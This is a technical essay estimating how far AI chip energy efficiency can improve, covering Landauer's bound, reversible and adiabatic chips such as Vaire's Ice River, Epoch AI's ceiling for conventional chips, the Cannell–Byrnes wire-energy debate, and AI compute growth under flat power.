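Converting the bound into a limit on AI chips requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, calls rough, assumes about ten for an 8-bit operation. The operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase slightly more. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or three million-fold.

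Ten erasures is close to the least that an irreversible 8-bit operation could manage. In a conventional multiplier each gate later overwrites its own output, which makes at least 64 erasures for the one-bit products and probably a few hundred in total. Moving data and controlling the chip add more. The table shows how the limit changes:

| Bits erased per operation | Limit (FLOP per joule) | Gap from 10^13 | Years to close at 40% a year | Years to close at 30% a year |
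|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000× | 44 | 57 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^18 | 300,000× | 37 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 30,000× | 31 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 3,000× | 24 | 31 |

Each tenfold increase in erasures brings the limit seven to nine years closer, so even a very poor guess at their number leaves more than two decades of growth. Reliability matters about as much. If reliable erasure required 63 kT instead of 0.69 kT, every limit in the table would fall by a factor of about 90, making the first row similar to the third.

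At 10^13 operations per joule, one operation now uses roughly 24 million kT. Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy for a single switch at about 1,000 kT in 2014. If that is still about right, one operation uses as much energy as 24,000 switches. The gap therefore comes from two factors of similar size. Each switch uses over a thousand times the bound, and the implied number of switches per operation is a few thousand times Forethought's ten erasures. Real gates also have to charge the wires connected to them, so the true number of switches is probably lower and the energy of each one higher.

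These dates assume that nothing stops progress before Landauer's bound does. Forethought expects only about two orders of magnitude of improvement from the current kind of chip, and further gains would need a different technology.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound does not limit a computation that never erases anything. Such a computation must be logically reversible, meaning each step's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. Bennett gives the example of adding one register to another. If x is 2 and y is 3, replacing y with x + y gives 5, and subtracting x restores the 3. No two starting states lead to the same result, so the entropy argument implies no minimum heat.

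An AND gate becomes reversible if it keeps its inputs alongside its output. Landauer described such a gate in 1961 but thought it was no use in practice, because a long program would fill the memory with leftover data that the machine would eventually have to erase.

In 1973 Bennett found a way round this problem. The machine computes the result, copies it to a blank register, and then runs the computation backwards to clear up the leftovers. Suppose it needs to work out (2 + 3) × 4:

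| Step | Scratch register | Result register |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 + 3 to the scratch register | 5 | 0 |
| Add scratch × 4 to the result register | 5 | 20 |
| Subtract 2 + 3 from the scratch register | 0 | 20 |

The scratch register is blank again, but the machine has not erased it in Landauer's sense. The machine still holds the original 2 and 3, so it can undo the first addition exactly.

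Uncomputing takes extra steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Bennett's original method takes twice as long as an ordinary computation. Researchers have since found ways to trade extra time against extra memory, and Bennett argues that a reversible program need not use much more of either. The machine also has to keep a copy of its input. It can erase this copy at the end, which takes one erasure per bit of input instead of one per step.

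Bennett describes two theoretical designs whose reversible steps would release less than kT ln 2 of heat, which critics have questioned whether any real machine could do. One computes with frictionless colliding balls. The other lets its parts drift at random with a slight push forwards, and its heat per step approaches zero as it slows down. Living cells do something similar when they copy DNA into RNA, a process that appears to be reversible in practice. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) mentions superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that dissipate less than the bound but apparently cannot be scaled up.

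### Recovering the charge

Avoiding erasure saves almost no energy in an ordinary chip, because each switching event uses over a thousand times Landauer's bound for other reasons. A reversible chip also has to avoid wasting the energy of its signals, which designers achieve with adiabatic circuits.

A conventional circuit charges a wire by suddenly connecting it, through a transistor, to the full supply voltage. For a wire of capacitance C and a supply voltage V, this turns ½CV² of energy into heat and stores another ½CV² on the wire. When the signal returns to 0, the circuit connects the wire to ground and the stored energy becomes heat too.

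An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage is never far below it. For a wire and transistor with resistance R, raising the voltage steadily over a time t produces approximately:

**heat = (RC / t) × CV²**

If the voltage ramp lasts 20 times RC, charging dissipates 0.05 CV² as heat, a tenth of the loss from sudden charging. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns most of the stored energy to the supply.

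*The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper from the London start-up Vaire, explains how a chip can do this repeatedly. The power supply also serves as the clock, and its voltage ramps up, holds, ramps down and holds again. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, produces the ramps and recovers the energy. Reversible logic is necessary because the circuit can remove charge from a wire gently only if it still holds the information that determines that charge, so it must keep the inputs until it has recovered the energy.

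All of this takes extra circuitry and more careful design. Hänninen and colleagues list added complexity and a lack of automated design tools as the main obstacles. Their proposal needs only minor changes to standard logic gates, and it cut switching energy about tenfold in a deliberately pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* presents a more sceptical view, because conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. If reversible logic saved none of that energy, even lossless logic would make a chip only 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient. An adiabatic design could avoid part of this loss by also charging the long wires gradually, but it could not use ordinary repeaters.

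### Heat, speed and the number of chips

A reversible computer running at a useful speed still releases some heat. According to Quanta Magazine, *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Hannah Earley, 2022) shows that this heat cannot be zero and gives the exact relationship between heat and speed. Earley was then at the University of Cambridge and is a co-founder of Vaire, which hopes to sell reversible chips.

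The formula for adiabatic charging shows the same trade-off. Running at half speed doubles the ramp time, which halves the heat per operation. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Earley told FirstPrinciples that an operator could then use twice as many chips and get the original total throughput for half the power.

If the operator kept using the full power supply, four times as many chips at half speed would do twice as much work, and a hundred times as many at a tenth of the speed would do ten times as much. Total work grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so reversible computing would replace much of the need for power with a need for more chips. Since chips cost far more than electricity, this is worthwhile only if power is very scarce or chips become much cheaper.

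AI suits this approach better than most computing because it already divides its work among many processors. Slow chips also run cool, so designers could stack them closely and shorten the distance data travels. But a chip that runs too slowly loses more energy to leakage than it saves on switching.

### Prototypes

Michael Frank, now at Vaire, began working on reversible chips in 1995 as a doctoral student in a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group built working prototypes, but industry took little interest because conventional chips were improving so quickly, and Frank left the field for a time. Frank later led a group at Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* presents that group's simulations of 2LAL, a fully adiabatic style of logic.

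Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog, reports that Frank's research at Sandia put the possible efficiency gain at up to 4,000-fold. No one has built a chip that comes close to this gain, which would equal about 25 years of progress at 40% a year, or 32 years at 30%.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonator on one piece of silicon. Frank says it is the first to do so. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

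Vaire measures its results by a recovery factor, the energy that the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. A conventional circuit loses everything and has a factor of 1. The share of energy saved is 1 minus the inverse of the factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives the measured values:

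| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 0% |
| Ice River adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% |

The adder result matches the 30% reported in Science News and is more relevant than the capacitor array result, because an adder performs computation while a capacitor array only stores and returns charge. Both results fell short of the simulation and of Vaire's earlier public claims. Fortune reported in May 2025 that, according to the company, initial tests showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025).

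A 29% energy saving means 1.41 times as much computation per joule, which is about equal to or slightly more than a year's gain in conventional AI chips. Vaire made Ice River on an old 22-nanometre process and compared it with conventional circuits, not with a modern AI chip. It ran at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the clock speed of a current GPU, and the company is aiming for 1 gigahertz. Reaching that speed will make energy recovery harder because faster voltage ramps lose more energy as heat.

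Better designs could improve on these figures. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire's second chip is meant to compete with conventional chips on power, performance and area together.

Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product. To match even the tenfold saving that Hänninen and colleagues simulated, Vaire would have to cut the adder's losses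 from 71% of the signal energy to 10%, and then do the same for a complete processor and its memory.

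## The efficiency ceiling for conventional chips

Conventional CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100 before reaching their physical limits, according to a 2023 Epoch AI model by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. This ceiling is far lower than the one set by Landauer's bound alone, because these chips turn the energy of every signal into heat and use much of that energy to charge wires. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved part of this gain.

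### How the model works

The model adds the energy used by a chip's transistors to the energy used by the wires between them:

**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²)**

Epoch AI gave each parameter a range, from the best value a conventional chip might ever reach to a more cautious one. The last column of the table shows how much the total energy changes across each range when the other parameters stay at their midpoints.

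| Parameter | Best case | Cautious case | Change in total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, and wires, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | 100× |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 6.3× |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | 5.5× |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 4.1× |
| Capacitance per centimetre of wire | 0.2 pF | 2 pF | 3.3× |

The energy per switch ranges from about 7 to 240 kT, which allows for the barrier a bit needs to survive thermal noise. The best-case number of switches is based on a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle. The cautious estimate of the number of switches allows for control circuits and other overhead. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that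 third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

With every parameter at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the switches use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10^-17, which would put the ceiling at 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Epoch AI instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the ceiling for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15, about half the midpoint figure. The simulation gives a lower result because a high energy value for either the switches or the wires is enough to make the total high.

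Dividing by 16 converts this to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, and Epoch AI summarises the remaining room for improvement as a factor of 50 to 1,000.

Most of this uncertainty concerns how many switches an operation needs, which depends more on chip design than on transistor physics. Improving any one of the other parameters has a limited effect. For example, wires that used no energy would only double the midpoint ceiling, because the transistors would still use energy.

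The model leaves out leakage, which Epoch AI expects to be negligible in modern transistors. It also leaves out most data movement, because its wire lengths cover only the wiring inside an arithmetic unit and not the path to memory. A plain 4-bit multiplier is also simpler than the circuits AI chips use for 4-bit work, which apply scales and keep running sums in 32 bits. The ceiling for real AI workloads is therefore probably lower than the model's central estimate.

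### Room left above today's chips

The table compares the ceiling with the most efficient chips for which both peak rates and power ratings are available. Rubin's ranges cover its two possible power settings.

| Precision | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | Best chip (FLOP per joule) | Room left | Years at 40% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | B200, 2.25 × 10^12 | 130× | 14 | 19 |
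| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | Rubin, 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 120× to 155× | 14 to 15 | 18 to 19 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | Rubin, 15.2 to 19.4 × 10^12 | 240× to 310× | 16 to 17 | 21 to 22 |

Chips would need to become 200 times as efficient as the H100 to reach the ceiling. That would take about 16 years at 40% a year, or 23 years if efficiency doubles every three years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling in 2038 or 2045, similar to the range of 2040 to 2048 when counting from today's chips.

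The 4-bit row is the most reliable because the model applies directly to 4-bit arithmetic. The other two rows depend on Epoch AI's assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times higher, at more than 500 times the B200's efficiency.

The model's uncertainty affects the estimated ceiling more than the choice of row does. Within one standard deviation, the 4-bit estimate ranges from about 50 to 1,500 times today's efficiency, which would take 12 to 28 years to reach at 30% to 40% growth a year.

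### Why progress would slow before the ceiling

These dates assume steady growth right up to the limit, which is unlikely. Epoch AI's figures for the H100 show how much would have to change. For each 4-bit operation's worth of work, the H100 switches roughly 900 transistors, each with about 240 nanometres of wire, at around 1 volt. To reach the model's midpoint values, designers would need to:

- use a third as many switches
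- make the wires five times shorter
- cut their capacitance per centimetre by a factor of three
- lower the voltage to about a quarter of a volt, which reduces V² by a factor of 17.

Together these changes would cut wire energy about 800-fold. The overall gain falls to about 200-fold after adding the transistors' own energy and allowing for uncertainty.

The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and that voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, with no change in capacitance. If wires shrink in proportion to gate spacing, wire energy would fall by a factor of only 1.7 in 15 years, or less than 4% a year. Faster progress would require using fewer switches and wires per operation.

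If the roadmap's values for 2037 proved final and designers reached the midpoint of 300 switches per operation, the 4-bit ceiling would be 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, only 12 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency. Chips would reach it in about 7 to 11 years if efficiency grew 30% to 40% a year. This case is pessimistic, since roadmaps can underestimate progress. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but a new transistor shape, the FinFET, later cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

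Lowering the voltage offers the largest gain of the four changes but is hard to achieve. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts. But at that voltage it passes at most about four times as much current when on as when off, so correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving. Circuit studies found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that level circuits run more slowly and leak for longer during each operation. Another estimate of the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, of which 0.3 volts is needed to drive enough current.

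Better wires involve trade-offs too. Thinner wires have slightly less capacitance but much more resistance, so signals take longer. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four, and the best insulating materials are often too brittle for chip manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would make the chip larger, so signals would have to travel further, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

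Chip buyers have had little reason to accept slower chips in return for lower energy use. Epoch AI calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. An operator who could not get more electricity, however, would value saving it at far more than its price.

### Cannell's argument about wires and brains

In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that chips have even less room to improve. The essay, published on the forum LessWrong, concerns the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI systems pass from human ability to something far beyond it within days or weeks. Cannell's argument about wires has four steps:

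1. A bit needs about 1 electronvolt (eV) of energy, or roughly 40 kT, to survive thermal noise reliably. At 0.1 eV, it flips so often that the computer needs complex error correction.
2. The shortest piece of wire that can hold a bit is about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy. A signal travels by passing from one such "tile" to the next, and each step uses up the energy of a bit.
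3. Sending a bit 1 millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules (fJ, each a thousandth of a picojoule), or 10 fJ at low voltage with error correction.
4. Wires in real chips use about this much energy, so they are already close to their limit.

Cannell then applies the same figures to the brain. Its wiring would need about 1 watt for reliable signalling and its synapses another 0.1 to 1 watt, while the whole brain uses about 10 watts. That would put the brain within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size that computes irreversibly. Graphics processors would be 10 to 100 times less efficient than their own limit allows, a somewhat smaller gap than in Epoch AI's model.

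If this is right, engineers will match the brain's efficiency only when conventional hardware has little room left to improve. In that case, an AI that had just reached human level could not become vastly more capable by designing much more efficient chips.

Cannell was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had described the brain's computation as about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, citing the many ions that neurons pump across their membranes for every signal. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell's follow-up essay, examines what a gain of that size would require. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each one uses 10^-13 joules. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 eV per operation, which is too little for a conventional computer to flip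 one switch reliably, let alone multiply a signal by a stored weight, as a synapse must. Only a largely reversible computer could be that efficient, and Cannell expects such a machine to be larger, slower or more sensitive to noise.

### Replies on reliability and wire physics

DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, disputed the first step, because a device can lower a bit's energy barrier before erasing it. In DaemonicSigil's simulations, with an error rate of 10^-15, forcing a particle over a fixed barrier took about 20 kT of energy, while lowering the barrier first took 0.81 kT. The lower-energy method was slow, taking about 1,200 times as long as the particle typically took to hop between neighbouring states.

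Cannell objected that lowering the barrier only moves the problem to the control mechanism, which must itself be reliable. DaemonicSigil answered that the mechanism moves the same way in every cycle, so it creates no new information to erase. The laboratory tests of Landauer's bound support DaemonicSigil on the principle, although they left out the energy used by the control equipment.

Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher whose work both of them had cited, later said in the discussion that the quoted figure of about 40 kT applied to conventional designs. He added that most analyses of lower-energy erasure ignore the energy needed to control it.

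The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the second step in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. In ordinary electronics, when the voltage at one end of a short wire (say, 100 micrometres) rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The bit does not pass from tile to tile, and different parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no information is lost along the way and Landauer's argument does not apply.

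Byrnes attributes the energy use of real wires to a voltage mismatch. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from electrical noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much simpler to build. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than they need to, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

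Engineers could close this gap by raising the voltage just before each transistor or by inventing switches that work at about 1 millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates:

- **Piezoelectric converters** turn a small voltage into mechanical stress in one tiny block, which produces a larger voltage in another.
- **Mechanical switches** make physical contact between two conductors. A moving arm can carry the charge of hundreds of electrons, so a low voltage can move it.
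- **Tunnel transistors** control a current through quantum tunnelling instead of an energy barrier that electrons have to climb.
- **Magnetic switches** use a current to flip a magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection. Those tested so far do not differ enough between on and off.

Some of these have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

Another commenter, spxtr, offered a counterexample that doesn't depend on new devices. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation, which is for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal power at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure. Cannell replied that real cable systems use 1 to 5 fJ, but that range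 includes the electronics at each end and is still below the supposed minimum of 10 fJ.

### The prize contest and what it settled

Much of this debate took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised to have Cannell's technical claims checked. It drew more than a hundred comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Epoch AI model, each won $150, and Cannell helped fund the prizes. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman on the subject, judged entrants on whether they made new and substantial technical arguments, not on whether they were right. The debate changed the mind of Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view but now called the tile model "likely invalid".

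In a reply to Byrnes, Cannell conceded part of the point about wires, regretting the word "fundamental" and describing the limit as a trade-off in which larger or slower wires can use less energy per bit. Cannell still considers the similar energy use of nerve fibres and chip wires, which are made of such different materials, evidence of a real barrier. Byrnes considers the match a coincidence, since the ordinary formula for charging a wire at 500 millivolts gives a similar number. A further comment traced the tile model to published work on the densest possible chips, which used tiles to estimate the energy of copying one switch's output to several others but used the ordinary formula for long wires.

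Physics therefore does not require wires to use at least about 10 fJ per millimetre, or reliable erasure to use 40 kT. Cannell's claims are more accurate as a description of conventional chips, which discard their signal energy and run their wires at transistor voltages. Nobody showed that a manufacturer could avoid either practice at an acceptable price.

The disagreement over wire energy affects the efficiency ceiling less than its six orders of magnitude suggest. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's model, wires use about 4 fJ per millimetre. Raising this to Cannell's 10 fJ would nearly halve the ceiling, and lowering it to zero, close to what Byrnes thinks possible, would double it. Only Cannell's higher figure of 100 fJ would change the ceiling greatly, reducing it about 14-fold.

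The implications for a fast takeoff remain disputed. Critics pointed out that an AI could also gain from better software or more chips, so an efficient brain would not rule out a takeoff. Byrnes doubts that energy efficiency matters much for AI risk. A machine using 1,000 times the brain's 10 watts would cost only about a dollar an hour to run at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. On a fixed power supply, though, the number of such machines would matter more than their running cost, and 1 gigawatt could power at most 100,000. Cannell's estimate that fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed, which helped make a fast takeoff look unlikely, is also long out of date.

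### Moving data with less energy

Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^13 synaptic operations per joule. Rubin already does nearly as many 8-bit operations per joule, but the brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Epoch AI estimates that reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules. If a GPU had to fetch one byte for each of 10^14 operations per second, the memory reads alone would take 4 kilowatts, 400 times what the brain uses. Real systems use much less energy per operation than this because batching lets a chip use each weight it fetches many times. Several technologies aim to directly reduce the energy needed to move data.

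**3D stacking** shortens the distance data travels by placing memory on top of the processor. AMD, which has sold processors with stacked cache memory since 2022, reported that bonding the layers directly used less than a third as much energy per bit as earlier stacking methods. The gain for a whole AI chip would be smaller. At 5 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory would draw about 880 of the chip's 2,300 watts when running at full speed. Cutting that by two thirds would make the chip about 1.3 times as efficient on work that keeps the memory running at full speed. Newer memory probably uses less than 5 picojoules per bit, which would reduce the gain. Stacking also makes cooling harder, because heat from one layer has to pass through another.

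**Optical links** lose little energy over distance but use a fixed amount to turn electrical signals into light and back. In 2025 Nvidia said building the optics into its network switches would cut the power of each 1.6-terabit-per-second connection from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 to 6 picojoules per bit. Networking and other equipment outside the servers uses about 9% of a facility's power, so even a 70% cut in all of it would save only about 6% of the facility's total.

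A team led by Columbia University reported a much more efficient optical link in 2025, at 0.12 picojoules per bit for the circuits that send and receive the signal, excluding the laser. A chip wire at today's voltage uses roughly 0.1 picojoules to carry a bit one millimetre, so the Columbia link would save energy only beyond about a millimetre, and Nvidia's only beyond more than five centimetres. Most wires inside a chip are far shorter than a millimetre. Cannell adds that optical parts are too bulky to replace them, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons. Byrnes, who disagrees with Cannell on much else, also knows of no plan that would replace most on-chip wiring with light.

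**Analogue in-memory computing** multiplies and adds where the weights are stored, so it doesn't have to move them. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current that flows equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. However, the chip has to convert its inputs to voltages and its results back to digital numbers.

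In 2023 IBM researchers reported 9.76 trillion operations per joule for a 64-core analogue chip with 8-bit inputs and outputs, including the energy used to convert between digital and analogue signals. This is 3.5 times the H100's rated efficiency and about the same as Rubin's. IBM used an older 14-nanometre process, so a chip made on a newer process could do better. But the chip was a research prototype that could hold only small models, and a full system would need more circuitry.

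Noise limits how far analogue circuits can improve. Random variation in the number of electrons makes the result less precise, and each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many electrons. Cannell estimates that a true 8-bit multiplication needs around 100,000 of them. At 0.1 eV each, that is 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per multiplication, or about 6 × 10^14 multiplications per joule, which is no better than Epoch AI's ceiling for digital chips. By the same reasoning, the minimum energy at 4 bits is several hundred times lower, so analogue computing has far more potential for models that tolerate low precision. Converting the results to digital form would then probably use most of the energy.

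**Superconducting logic** uses circuits with no electrical resistance, which need temperatures of about 4 kelvin. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor from more than 20,000 superconducting junctions and estimated that each junction uses 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch. They calculated that even if refrigeration multiplies this by 1,000, to 1.4 × 10^-18 joules, the technology would be about 80 times as efficient as 7-nanometre transistors.

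That comparison covers only logic, not a complete AI system. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about four million times as many components as the Yokohama processor, and superconducting junctions are much larger than transistors. A large model would also need far more memory than anyone has built from superconducting circuits. If its weights were kept in ordinary memory at room temperature, reading each bit would still take several picojoules, and every wire into the cold chamber would carry in heat that the refrigerator would have to remove.

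## How much AI could grow on a flat power supply

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of 4 to 6 times). The power those training runs draw has roughly doubled each year. The remaining growth, a factor of about 2.5 a year, did not need a larger power supply, but much of that growth cannot continue.

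### Where recent growth came from

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into four factors. Each year, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Utilisation may also have risen by a factor of 1.1 a year, although only 22 models had usable data. The four multiply to fourfold growth a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly.

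Some of the extra speed came from chips that draw more power. The rated power of Nvidia's leading chip rose from 300 watts in 2017 to 700 in 2022, or 18% a year. Dividing the 1.41-fold annual growth in speed by 1.18 leaves a factor of about 1.2 for better efficiency. The growth in power per chip, multiplied by the growth in the number of chips, gives the observed doubling of power.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Prospects on flat power |
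|---|---|---|
| More power | 2.0 | None |
| Longer runs | 1.5 | Close to their limit |
| More operations per joule | 1.2 | Can continue |
| Higher utilisation | 1.1 | About threefold in total at most |

The newer estimate of fivefold growth covers a later period and only language models. Lower precision may explain part of the difference. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) allows for one extra doubling of efficiency over five years as developers switch to 8-bit training, which would raise the yearly gain from 33% to 52%. For developers who have already switched, the only remaining gain from lower precision is the smaller one from 4-bit training.

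Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g, and a run of length T has to finish by a set date. Its effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T equals 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold:

**longest useful run = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months**

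Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around 2027. If progress slowed, waiting would bring less benefit and longer runs would make sense. But on a fixed power supply, a longer run doesn't increase total computation, because it only shifts power to one model from other work.

Developers could also give their largest run a bigger share of the power. The biggest runs of 2025 drew about 150 megawatts, or 0.5% of the 30 gigawatts needed to run all the world's AI chips. If that total had stopped growing, the largest run could still have doubled its power every year for about four years before using a tenth of it. Epoch AI similarly expects training runs could keep growing for a time even if a developer's total computing grew more slowly. Flat power would therefore limit the power for experiments and user services before it stopped the growth of the largest runs.

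### Five and ten years of flat power

The scenarios below assume a fixed amount of power whose uses stay the same. The hardware rates, 26% and 40% a year, are Epoch's two estimates for AI chips. For algorithmic progress, the threefold rate is the standard historical estimate, and the 1.57-fold rate is Patel and Han's figure for equal training budgets.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Hardware progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
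|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 1.26× | 3× | 10× |
| None | 40% | 1.4× | 5× | 29× |
| 1.57× | 26% | 2.0× | 30× | 920× |
| 1.57× | 40% | 2.2× | 51× | 2,600× |
| 3× | 26% | 3.8× | 770× | 600,000× |
| 3× | 40% | 4.2× | 1,300× | 1.7 million× |
| Recent trend for frontier training: 3× | All sources of compute growth: 5× | 15× | 760,000× | 580 billion× |

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year on a flat power supply, instead of 15-fold. Frontier training would take two years to gain what it has recently gained in one. At the lower rate of algorithmic progress, that would take three and a half to four years, and with better hardware alone, 8 to 12 years.

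The 15-fold trend applies only to the largest training runs, which have grown faster than AI computing as a whole. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so with threefold algorithmic progress the industry's effective compute grew about eightfold. Fourfold growth is about a third slower than that on a logarithmic scale.

The scenarios rest on these assumptions:

- Facility overheads and utilisation stay constant, and operators spend every saving on more computation.
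- Operators keep replacing old chips at a steady pace, so the average chip in use improves as fast as new ones do.
- Hardware progress continues for ten years. A 29-fold gain fits within the roughly 200-fold ceiling for conventional chips, but progress could slow well before the ceiling.
- The hardware rates and the algorithmic rates do not count the same saving twice, as they would if both included lower precision.
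- Algorithms keep improving at the same rate even though computation grows more slowly.

Growth in effective compute can be translated roughly into gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the score rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

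By this rule, 15-fold growth should add 18 points a year. The best score has actually risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so the rule is only approximate. Fourfold growth would add about 9 points a year, twofold growth 4 or 5, and better hardware alone about 2.

### Whether software progress needs growing compute

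The assumption about algorithms is the weakest. Some of the best past improvements saved more computation the larger the model, so they would have brought less progress on a constant budget. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 has no effect until the developer has more compute.

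Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic groups already do. There is some evidence that they would find them. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, some of the ideas behind that improvement may have come from laboratories with much larger budgets.

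A more immediate problem is that researchers test most ideas by training models, and a developer with flat power could not run many more of these experiments each year. Extra researchers, human or AI, would make up for this only if careful thought can replace computation.

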